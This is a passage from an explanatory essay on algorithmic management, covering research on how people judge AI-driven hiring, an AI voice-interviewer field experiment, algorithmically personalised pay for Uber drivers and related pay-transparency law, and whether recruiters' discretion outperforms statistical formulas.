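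Some of the explanations given to participants justified a decision by describing a similar person from the past who had turned out badly. One participant objected that something else might have affected that person. Such an explanation may accurately describe how a model works, but it gives the rejected person a reason about somebody else. In a follow-up, 65 people compared four kinds of explanation for refusals of loans and car insurance. They liked this kind least and consistently preferred a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. But a rejected applicant normally sees only one kind of explanation, and among 325 people who each saw one kind or none, the kind made little difference.

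The idea that software can't take account of the individual also appears in research on hiring. In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023) asked people online to imagine applying for a job. In the first of four experiments, 249 participants rated the fairness of CV screening from 0 to 10. Screening by a hiring manager alone scored 7.95, by a manager assisted by an algorithm 4.97, and by an algorithm alone 3.79.

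In the second experiment, even participants who were shortlisted rated the process lower when an algorithm made the decision (5.11) than when a manager did (7.30). Ratings from people the algorithm had shortlisted did not differ significantly from those of people the manager had rejected. In the third experiment, the belief that an algorithm would miss a candidate's unique characteristics accounted for 31% to 48% of the gap between ratings of algorithms and managers, depending on the method of analysis.

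The gap between manager and algorithm in the first of these experiments is about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 among the university staff. One likely reason is that participants gave an imaginary hiring manager nearly 8 out of 10, while the university's employees rated a human resources team below the midpoint of the scale, so an algorithm could come close with a lower score. More than a third of the participants in Lavanchy and colleagues' first experiment failed the attention checks, though including them did not change the result.

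These experiments predate the spread of conversational AI, but participants in a newer one also strongly preferred human decision-makers. In 2026 Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied the systems' features independently to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a system.

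| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A person will look again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
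| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The experiment also tests the two accounts of why procedure matters. People valued a second look practically the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. The value of an explanation or of having a person decide did not rise with the error rate either.

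This suggests that applicants value these things partly for their own sake, in line with the second account. Wang and colleagues point out other possible explanations. Applicants may trust a second look less when the system errs often, or may assume that an employer who offers one has a better system than the stated error rate implies. The choices were also hypothetical, and the second look had no drawbacks, whereas a real applicant might have to wait weeks for one.

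### An AI interviewer and real applicants

The strongest counterevidence comes from real job applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

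The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. Recruiters made the decisions in all three groups after reviewing the recording, a transcript and the results of a language and reasoning test.

Applicants assigned to the AI received offers in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a recruiter, an increase of 12%. They were also more likely to start the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and to be working there a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). Of the firm's recruiters, 36% had predicted that offers would decrease and 15% that they would increase. In a September 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

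Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, because they could talk to the AI at any time, even right after receiving the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a slot. The firm's procedure may also have raised the share, because the voice agent called applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores on average, so some may have expected it to be more lenient.

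In a survey after the interview, applicants interviewed by AI and those interviewed by a recruiter did not differ significantly in how fair they thought the interview was, how comfortable they felt or how far they thought the interviewer valued their time. They rated their likelihood of recommending the firm at an average of 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but 3.30% of those it interviewed reported discrimination because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Among applicants who added comments, 71% of those interviewed by AI wrote positively about the interview, compared with 52% of those interviewed by a recruiter.

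Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and the difference in reported discrimination is based on 22 reports in the human group and 62 in the larger AI group. According to the interview transcripts, 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the voice agent broke down in another 7% of interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that the findings come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study ended.

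The transcripts also provide some evidence about whether applicants got a better hearing from the AI or from human recruiters. AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 in human interviews, and half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters ended calls early much more often than the AI did because the applicant did not meet some requirement, which saves time but means the applicant doesn't get to say much. However, applicants asked the AI fewer questions.

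The AI drew out more information from applicants, but recruiters gave its interviews less weight when deciding on offers. Among people who applied in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points if a recruiter had conducted the interview, but by only about 7 if the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the language test.

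These results conflict with the earlier experiments less than they seem to. Newman and colleagues varied who made the decision, while Jabarian and Henkel varied who asked the questions and left every decision to a person. Applicants in the Philippines therefore still had a human decision-maker, the feature that Wang and colleagues found job seekers value most. But the results are evidence against the broader claim that people feel demeaned whenever they have to talk to a machine. People who imagine a hiring process may picture an attentive manager, while real applicants for a call-centre job are more likely to get a busy recruiter with a script.

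### The norm and its manner

A dismissal system can be polite to a worker without giving her a hearing. Suppose the warehouse adds a language model that writes to her before she is dismissed, asks what happened and thanks her for her answer. If the answer only goes into a file and the system dismisses her because of her pick rate, she has not had a hearing. She has had one if the answer goes to a manager, or to a program, with the power to stop the dismissal, even though the messages she receives could be exactly the same in both cases.

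Her satisfaction would not reliably distinguish the two versions. Folger found, as did Lind and colleagues, that people can feel better for having had their say even when it makes no difference. This helps an employer that wants fewer complaints, but it makes a satisfaction survey a poor test of whether anyone has listened. Greenberg's study raises a similar problem. His advice was about how to make workers "less likely to hurt the company", and a sensitive explanation could do that without restoring anyone's pay. Binns and colleagues also worry about explanations that make a decision seem more just by exploiting cognitive biases.

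A better test is to change the worker's answer and see whether the decision changes. The employer could run the same record through the process several times, once with no explanation, once with a poor excuse and once with an account of training two newcomers. If every version leads to dismissal, the process includes a request for an explanation but doesn't give the worker a real chance to be heard. Managers can fail this test too, because some make up their minds before the meeting.

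Reasons have to be judged differently, by whether they are true. A language model given only the outcome can still write a considerate letter about it. If the letter says that the company carefully weighed the worker's contribution, when the system used only her pick rate, it is less honest than a curt note that gives the number. Interactional justice requires both respect and honest reasons, so better wording can't make up for false reasons. A true account also shows her what she would have to dispute in an appeal.

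Whether a machine can show respect is harder to settle. If respect means being free from insult, impatience and prejudice, the experiment in the Philippines suggests that software can sometimes do better than people. Someone whom recruiters have treated with contempt has good reason to prefer software. But the second account of procedure is about what people learn from their treatment about their standing with others, and a machine's courtesy is weaker evidence of that. A manager who spends twenty minutes with the worker who had no excuse gives up time he could have used otherwise, and has to tell her to her face that she is losing her job. An employer can have software spend twenty minutes with every worker at almost no cost, so those conversations are weak evidence of how much any of the workers matters to the employer.

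## Pay set separately for each worker

The workers in Greenberg's theft study at least knew that the company had cut their pay by 15%, and that everyone else at the plant had taken the same cut. When software sets pay separately for each worker and each job, a worker may not be able to tell whether she has had a pay cut, let alone ask why.

### What a common rate does for workers

Suppose the warehouse pays every picker £13 an hour. A picker knows on Monday what she will earn by Friday (predictability), and she can check that the colleague beside her gets the same rate (equal pay for equal work). She can ask for more (room to negotiate), and if her payslip looks wrong, she can go to her manager (a known person to ask). A single posted rate provides much of this, so nobody has to write most of it down.

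The warehouse then switches to an app that calculates a rate for each person and each shift. On Tuesday it offers her £104 for eight hours and offers a colleague £112 for the same shift. They will only find out if they compare phones. Michigan Public's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) describes two brothers who drive for Uber and who sat in the same room with their apps open and got different offers for nearly identical jobs. Such a comparison can't show why the offers differed. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, one interviewee says workers often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced people.

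She also can't plan her week, because she won't know Wednesday's rate until the app offers it. She can accept or refuse the offer, but she can't ask for £110 instead. According to *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025), platforms often don't need to negotiate with workers before setting a wage. Her manager can't explain a rate he didn't set. When he set rates himself, he needed a reason he could give her to her face, which limited the rates he could choose.

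Human managers have never set pay entirely fairly. They have always guessed how little a new recruit would accept, and someone who bargains well may earn more than an equally good colleague, so room to negotiate conflicts with equal pay. Software lets an employer make the same guess with far more information and repeat it for every shift.

### Why a firm would make different offers

Economists call the lowest pay a worker would accept her reservation wage. If a job is worth *v* to a firm and the firm offers *w*, it gains *v* − *w* when the worker accepts and nothing when she refuses. Its expected gain is therefore:

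(*v* − *w*) × (probability that the worker accepts *w*)

A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the firm. Suppose a job is worth 20 to the firm, which believes the lowest wage Ana would accept is equally likely to be anything between 8 and 18. The chance that she accepts an offer *w* is then (*w* − 8)/10, and the firm's expected gain, (20 − *w*)(*w* − 8)/10, is largest at 14, halfway between 8 and 20. If the firm believes Ben's minimum is between 12 and 22, perhaps because he has other work to fall back on, the same calculation gives 16. They would do the job equally well, but Ben gets the higher offer because he is more likely to refuse a low one. This example illustrates the incentive and is not any company's documented formula.

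If the firm had to offer Ana and Ben the same pay, it would choose 15. The table compares this single offer with personal offers, and with those of a firm that knows each worker's exact reservation wage and pays only that amount whenever it is below 20.

| Expected result when each is offered one job | Same offer (15) | Personal offers (14 and 16) | Exact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted, out of two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
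| Firm's gain | 5.0 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| Workers' gain above their reservation wages | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0 |

With these numbers, personal offers get no extra work done. On average they cost Ana 0.65, of which Ben gets 0.35 and the firm 0.2. If the firm knows exactly the lowest pay each worker will accept, it can pay Ben 19 when he won't accept less, without also paying Ana 19. It then fills almost twice as many jobs, but it keeps the whole gain.

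A firm can estimate a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept, more closely by watching which offers she refuses. Suppose Ana's is 13 and doesn't change. If she accepts 14, the firm's best next offer is still 14, but if she refuses, the firm concludes that her reservation wage is between 14 and 18, and its best next offer rises to 17. By refusing, she gives up a gain of 1 today but earns 3 more on each later job, as long as the firm takes her refusal at face value. She can't afford to refuse if her rent is due tonight, so a system that learns this way would tend to pay the least to people who need the money most. Competition limits this, because Ana has no reason to accept 14 if another firm offers her 15 for similar work.

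### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the legal scholar Dubal (2023) argued that ride-hailing companies were already paying this way. Dubal uses "discrimination" in its economic sense, so the differences in pay need not follow race or sex. The evidence came from fieldwork with drivers, which can show how they experience variable pay but not how the software calculates it. *The House Always Wins*, Dubal's shorter essay for the LPE Project, describes people who do the same work for the same company at the same time for different hourly pay, under a system so obscure that they can hardly predict or understand their earnings.

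In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed payment records for more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained these records by using their legal right to a copy of their data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers.

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and take a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the risk of cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

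Average hourly pay fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change (adjusted for inflation) to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, and are before fuel, insurance and repairs. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. By that measure, pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits between jobs. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on many new drivers, which could lengthen waits under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of other changes at the time.

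Some drivers lost much more than others. Of the 114 with complete records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before.

The study found that Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, as Uber says, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. This helps explain how the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, while its average percentage stayed the same. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, cites the study as showing that Uber's share "increased substantially",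 which is true of the median but not of the average.

Drivers could not easily have discovered any of this. Uber had removed passengers' fares from their weekly statements, and it later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver who had asked before the ban recalled, "The lady paid £64 but I was getting exactly 50%". When another complained to Uber about its share, the company told him he had accepted the price by taking the trip. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each fare.

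The researchers tested how predictable pay was by training a statistical model on each year's trips and using it to predict pay the following year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022. The one trained on 2022 did far worse than guessing the average on 2023, so what experienced drivers had learned about which trips paid well probably became much less useful too. But the model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had become predictable again, at least for someone with the pooled records of many drivers. The model relied on details of the trip such as distance and time of day, so its success also suggests that most of the variation in pay came from the trips. Pay could still have differed by a few per cent between drivers, which would matter to someone who drives full-time.

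*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026), the newest study, tests directly for personal differences by examining Uber's move to algorithmic pay in the United States in 2022. Uber didn't switch everywhere at once, so Kala could compare changes in pay between places that had switched and places that hadn't. Algorithmic pay reduced drivers' average earnings per trip and increased inequality between them. Earnings per trip fell more for drivers who rejected fewer offers. This fits the example of Ana, and Kala considers it consistent with an algorithm that learns drivers' reservation wages from the offers they accept and reject.

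The two studies' findings conflict in places. Kala found that waits and fares fell, whereas in Britain both rose. Kala's comparison isolates the algorithm's effect better, because a national change in demand or in the number of drivers would affect both kinds of place. The British drivers whose hourly pay held up also accepted slightly more offers than the rest, which seems to contradict Kala's finding about drivers who seldom refuse. Both can be true, because a driver who accepts nearly every offer may earn less per trip but spend less time waiting.

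### Uber's reply and the case for variable pay

Uber told the BBC (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*) that it did not recognise the British study's figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, the company also denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or using a driver's history of accepting and rejecting trips to personalise pay.

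The denial is hard to reconcile with what Uber's chief executive told investors. Binns and colleagues quote him as saying that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He may have been thinking mainly of which trips each driver sees. Even if Uber offered every driver the same price for a given trip, it could still make their hourly earnings differ by showing the better trips to some of them. Kala's result is evidence against the denial, but Kala inferred the algorithm's behaviour from patterns in pay and did not inspect the algorithm itself.

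Uber's main argument for dynamic pricing is that it can raise pay for unattractive trips. Under a fixed rate, a trip to a remote village pays the same per mile as one across town, even though the driver will probably return without a passenger. Drivers turn it down and the passenger is stranded. A higher price for that trip helps both the driver and the passenger. Kala's findings of shorter waits and lower fares suggest that the benefits can be real.

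This is a good argument for varying pay by trip, but not for paying Ana less than Ben for the same trip. Varying pay by trip is compatible with equal pay as long as any driver would get the same offer. To justify paying Ana less, a firm would have to show that knowing people's reservation wages gets more work done, as in the last column of the table, and even then the workers might get none of the gain.

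Some cases fall between the two. Drivers told the *Irish Examiner* that after a long trip the algorithm offers them less for the journey home, because it calculates that they won't want to return empty. Any driver in that position might get the same offer, so the pay need not be set individually, but it still takes advantage of the driver's weak position.

### Salaries in ordinary jobs

There is much less evidence about salaried work. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data to See How Low a Wage* (Sheera, 2026) cites a report from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth that technology vendors in the United States are selling the ride-hailing model to other sectors. That shows such products exist, but not how they change anyone's pay.

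In 2020 unionised employees at IBM in Japan complained that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on raises. According to Fordham Law News, a labour relations commission investigated, and IBM agreed in a settlement to tell the union which 40 categories of data were involved. The union can now ask about specific categories, but the list doesn't show how much each one counts, so an employee still can't work out why her raise was smaller than her colleague's.

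A salary tool could reproduce the gap between Ana and Ben without anyone intending it. If it learns from offers that past candidates accepted, it will recommend lower pay for people who resemble those who accepted less. An employer makes far fewer salary offers to each person than Uber makes trip offers, so it can learn less from refusals. A candidate's previous salary can instead give it a fair idea of what she would accept.

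### Remedies aimed at pay

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive bans employers from asking applicants about their pay history and requires them to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough to negotiate. It also protects workers who disclose their pay in order to enforce equal pay rights. These rules would help Ana because she could see that the range went up to 16 and could ask Ben what he was getting.

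However, the Directive's purpose is equal pay regardless of gender, according to King & Spalding's *The EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026). If Ana and Ben were both women, the gap between their pay would not raise an equal pay issue under the Directive. Many platform workers may also find the Directive hard to use, because it covers people in an employment relationship. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all of Uber's Dutch drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

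Most member states missed the 7 June 2026 deadline to write the Directive into national law. Only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met it, according to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a compliance vendor's tracker updated in November. The National Law Review's *Pay Transparency Compliance Underway Across the EU* (2026) reports that Greece had followed by early August. Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands were among those that missed the deadline, and Sweden has said it may not comply at all. The European Commission refused an extension and signalled that it may take legal action, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

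Worker Info Exchange is using data protection law instead. Its international foundation filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The case became public at the start of September 2026 and covers about 241,000 drivers in Britain and six EU countries. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the official extract of the writ, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates trips by solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. It also alleges that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data. The foundation wants the court to stop both practices, order Uber to destroy the data and award compensation. Uber rejects the allegations, and the case was still pending in December 2026. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August,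 but that case concerned deactivations, not pay.

The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% had lost income, by an average of €7,508. Those averages cover only drivers who lost income, so they don't show the effect on a typical driver. The estimates also aren't fully independent of the British study, because Worker Info Exchange collected drivers' records for both.

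Winning would not necessarily bring equal pay. Article 22 concerns how a company reaches a decision, so Uber might comply by giving humans a real role in setting pay and still offer two drivers different amounts. An order to destroy the data would do more, because the system would lose much of what it has learned about each driver.

Personalised pay is generally legal in the United States if it respects minimum wage and anti-discrimination law, according to Dubal, cited in Fordham Law News. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that reclassifying drivers as employees would give them a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to unionise, but Uber and Lyft could still personalise pay above the floor. The article also discusses whether a ban on personalised pay should rule out all app-based bonuses or allow those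 that a company offers to all workers on the same terms.

Both chambers of Colorado's legislature passed House Bill 26-1210 in May 2026, but the governor vetoed it on 2 June, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). The bill would have prohibited employers from setting individual wages with algorithms that analyse surveillance data, including inferences about a worker's personal characteristics and online behaviour. Employers could still have based pay on seniority or on the tasks a job required, if they told workers beforehand which data they used and how. Paying more for a longer trip would have been lawful, but paying less to a driver who seldom refuses trips probably would not. It is less clear whether a bonus for unusually good work would have been allowed. Workers could also have asked what data their employer held, and corrected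 or challenged it.

A similar Illinois bill, the *Surveillance-Based Wage Discrimination Act*, would bar employers, with some exemptions, from using surveillance data in an automated decision system to help set an individual employee's wage. Both workers and the attorney general could sue under it. The bill was in the House Rules Committee at its last recorded action on 27 March 2026, according to LegiList's *Surveillance-Based Wages*. Shoppers have gained more legal protection than workers. By July 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had enacted laws against using personal data to set individual prices, though New Jersey's covers only groceries, according to EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026).

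## Whether human discretion improves decisions

So far the warehouse manager has used his discretion well, but he could also have used it to favour a friend. How much workers and employers lose when software replaces managers' discretion depends on how well managers use it on average, and most research on hiring suggests that they often use it badly.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to an undisclosed low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green (48% of applicants), yellow (32%) or red (20%). The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

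The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for lasting differences between locations. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Recruiters still made the decisions, so this result shows the value of giving them the rating, not what would have happened if the firms had hired by the rating alone.

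The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without a job. A recruiter might do this because he knows something good about the yellow applicant, or because he is biased or mistaken. In their model, a recruiter values each applicant at:

(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

Here *a* is the applicant's worth to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared interest, and *k* is how much *b* influences him. The recruiter has to estimate *a* from the rating and his own impressions. Recruiters with better private information make more exceptions, but so do recruiters with a higher *k*. Recruiters who make many exceptions should end up with better workers than those who make few if information is the main cause, and with worse workers if bias or error matters more.

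A recruiter with few green applicants will hire more yellow ones regardless of judgment, so Hoffman and colleagues divided each recruiter's exceptions by the largest number possible given that recruiter's applicants and vacancies. They compared recruiters at the same location and adjusted for the number of applicants, the mix of ratings, the share hired and local unemployment. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

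Some recruiters might still have made exceptions because their green applicants were weak. To check this, the researchers looked at people whom a recruiter had passed over one month but hired later. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had been passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. The data don't include job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like an exception. However, the main result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

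Tenure is a narrow measure of a good hire, since a slow worker may stay and a good one may leave for a better job. The researchers also had output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people. Neither measure would capture help given to colleagues, which the warehouse worker's pick rate also missed, though people in these jobs worked alone. The recruiters didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

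Some exceptions may still have been right, and a firm might do better to cap them than to ban them. Hoffman and colleagues expect recruiters' private knowledge to be more valuable in hiring for complex jobs. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up useful information missing from CVs and other metrics.

### Why formulas beat experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with statistical formulas in a 1954 book. In a 1996 preface, excerpted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly favoured the formulas, as the early ones did.

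The main summary of the evidence on hiring and university admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues. It covers 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how people would do. The experts had essentially the same information as the formulas, and often more. The table shows how closely the predictions matched the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

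| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For job performance, that is about 19% for formulas and 8% for experts. Even the formulas leave about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, so an employer that relies on one will still misjudge many individuals.

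Experts do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may usually give more weight to test results than to the interview, but do the opposite for a candidate who charmed her. Researchers can estimate the weights she usually applies, put them into a formula and use it for every candidate. Such formulas typically predict better than the experts they are based on, so most of an expert's departures from her usual weights are errors.

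The samples are small and mostly decades old, and under the strictest statistical correction the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Researchers usually measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, so they were testing predictions of another human judgment. People also supplied many of the formulas' inputs, such as interview ratings. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. On that view, an employer could have a manager ask the worker what happened and then apply a fixed rule to the worker's answer. Few employers do anything like this, since practitioners seldom combine information mechanically (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020).

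### Newer comparisons in hiring

Those studies tested simple formulas, but recent experiments compare recruiters with AI. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They asked most applicants to record answers to five set questions. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the 1,019 completed interviews on the same criteria, though the tool used only transcripts.

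About a year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see who had found a new job or role and how senior they were. The AI's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended too much on the first answer and were too close together to distinguish applicants well. Shortlists based on the AI's scores would also have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities by over 7 points.

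The AI tool was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three human experts. Its advantage may therefore be the one Kuncel and colleagues describe, applying experts' judgment more consistently than an expert does. A LinkedIn profile shows that another employer hired someone, but not how well she did the job. If those employers used similar software, the tool's success could also partly reflect agreement between programs.

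Good scoring can't help with applicants who have already dropped out. When Avery and colleagues asked applicants to record an interview, only 40% did so, including fewer women than men. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, and 85% continued when they only had to confirm that they were still interested.

A larger experiment, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), randomly divided 36,862 applicants for a junior developer job between two procedures. In one, recruiters chose finalists using CVs and an automated CV score. In the other, they used reports from an AI interview that included a coding task. Interviewers who didn't know which procedure a finalist had come through then passed 54% of the AI group and 34% of the CV group. Because recruiters chose the finalists in both procedures, the experiment is less informative about human discretion than its size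 suggests.

Each group had 35 finalists, so the gap amounts to about seven people. Its standard error is 12 percentage points, so the true difference probably lies between about −4 and 44 points. Two of the authors work for the company that sells the AI interviewer. More importantly for the value of discretion, people chose the finalists in both groups, as they did in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with voice interviews. If the AI interview helped, it gave recruiters better information.

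In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) asked 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two candidates for each of ten vacancies. The candidates in a pair had similar education and experience, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. The language model GPT-4o-mini chose between the same pairs. The researchers scored the recruiters and the AI by how often they agreed with a typical AI choice. The recruiters' scores most closely matched a mixture of 89% coin tosses and 11% AI decisions.

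Abril and colleagues point out that a coin toss between two equally qualified candidates is fair, while a model that always prefers the same one is consistent but not fair. But their scale measures only agreement with the AI, so a recruiter who consistently followed an unrelated rule of her own could also look random. Because the candidates were so evenly matched, the experiment can't show whether people or software pick better workers.

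*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, selected women and men at more equal rates than its software would have alone. The recruiters search a database for candidates to contact about a vacancy, and since 2023 the software has first shown them a list of suggestions, which they can ignore. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies and divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so that 1 means equal treatment. If Jobindex had contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list reached 0.81, and those who looked at it before searching for themselves reached 0.85.

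Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how hard a vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the vacancies. The ratio also doesn't adjust for qualifications, and Jobindex doesn't know who got hired. Still, the software at Jobindex disadvantaged women more than recruiters did, whereas the tool that Avery and colleagues tested favoured women more than recruiters did. This may be because the Danish system was trained on data from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. An employer therefore can't know whether people or software will be less biased without testing the particular system.

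### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula, because it doesn't account for the broken leg, which settles the matter. The warehouse worker's training duties were the same kind of fact.

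People often think a case is an exception to a statistical prediction when it isn't. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Huq cites two studies in which probation officers could change a statistical estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime. In both, the officers' changes made the estimates less accurate.

How often a manager must be right depends on which mistakes matter most. In the earlier example, 100 workers have identical low output, but 90 have stopped trying and 10 have been training newcomers. The rule dismisses them all. Suppose a manager asks each worker for an explanation and believes nine of the ten trainers. If he is credulous, he also believes 20 of the others, who make up similar stories. If he checks the stories with the newcomers, he believes only two of the others.

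| Result for 100 workers | Rule alone | Credulous manager | Manager who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers wrongly dismissed | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Others wrongly kept | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 79 | 97 |
| Penalty points if a wrongful dismissal counts ten times | 100 | 30 | 12 |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, overriding the rule helps only when the manager's overrides are right more than half the time. If wrongly dismissing someone is *c* times as bad as wrongly keeping someone, he has to be right in more than 1/(1 + *c*) of his overrides, which is one in eleven when *c* is ten. A study that counted all mistakes equally would show that the credulous manager made things worse, even though he saved nine good workers' jobs. The argument is weaker in hiring, where a recruiter who makes an exception for one applicant takes the job away from another.

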